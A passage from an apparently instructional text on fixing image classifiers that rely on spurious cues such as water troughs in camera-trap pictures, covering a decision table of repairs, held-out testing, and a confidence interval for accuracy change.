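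A fuller test would compare the chosen remedies with the same remedies shuffled among the questions, and with every remedy applied to every question. If the chosen remedies reached 46%, the shuffled ones 35% and the full set 48%, then matching remedies to questions by prediction would add 11 points, and would come within 2 points of the full set while avoiding most of the extra computation. It would also help to know GPT-5's own score, because a team could simply use GPT-5 instead if it did much better alone.

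### A short decision table

| What corrected the answer in testing | Repair to try first | Harm to check for |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the cue | Retrain the last layer on balanced pictures; if that fails, use group weighting | Greater reliance on another cue |
| A clearer or closer view | Crop before shrinking, then improve the camera or add another angle | Loss of useful surroundings |
| Nothing, and specialists can't identify the object either | Record it as unidentified | Too many missing records from one site |
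| A new name or description | Change the label text | Lookalikes receiving the new label |
| Reference pictures only | Add reference pictures or train a new class | Matches based on the background |
| Naming the subject in a factual question | Have the model name the subject first | Confident answers about the wrong subject |
| Supplying the fact | Retrieve text about the subject | Text about a lookalike |

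If either of two changes corrects the classifier's answer, the team can reasonably start with the one that takes less work. Replacing a trough in one test picture is easy, but other pictures will contain troughs too, so the team has to compare how much work each permanent repair would take.

### Verifying a repair on new pictures

A team should divide its labelled pictures before it looks for faults. It can use one part to find and repair the fault, another to choose settings such as λ or α, and the last only once, at the end, to test the repair. All the pictures from one camera should go into the same part, because frames from a burst are nearly identical.

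The final part must include images that the classifier got right before the repair. Accuracy on a set of only failures starts at zero and can't fall, so it can't show whether the repair causes new errors. The ResNet-50's new last layer corrected 27% of held-out failures but hardly improved overall accuracy.

Suppose a repair corrects b answers and spoils c of them among n new pictures. The change in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are

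$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If a repair corrects 60 answers and makes 25 correct ones wrong among 2,000 pictures, accuracy rises by 1.75 points, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.7. Repeating the calculation separately for hirolas without troughs and for small animals will show whether accuracy improved where it needed to. Size matters because Fatima and colleagues found that the effect of a changed background tripled as objects shrank.

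The team should then repeat the test that identified the cause. If replacing troughs used to change accuracy by 18 points and now changes it by 2, the repair has reduced the classifier's reliance on troughs. If accuracy rose but replacing troughs still changes it by 18 points, the gain came from something else, perhaps the extra training. To measure the effect of extra training alone, the team can retrain a control classifier on the same number of randomly chosen pictures.

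Finally, running the same test on fences, lighting and other likely cues can show whether the classifier has switched from one cue to another. At least some of these pictures should come from a new site, because the earlier checks could all miss a cue that is present at every old site.
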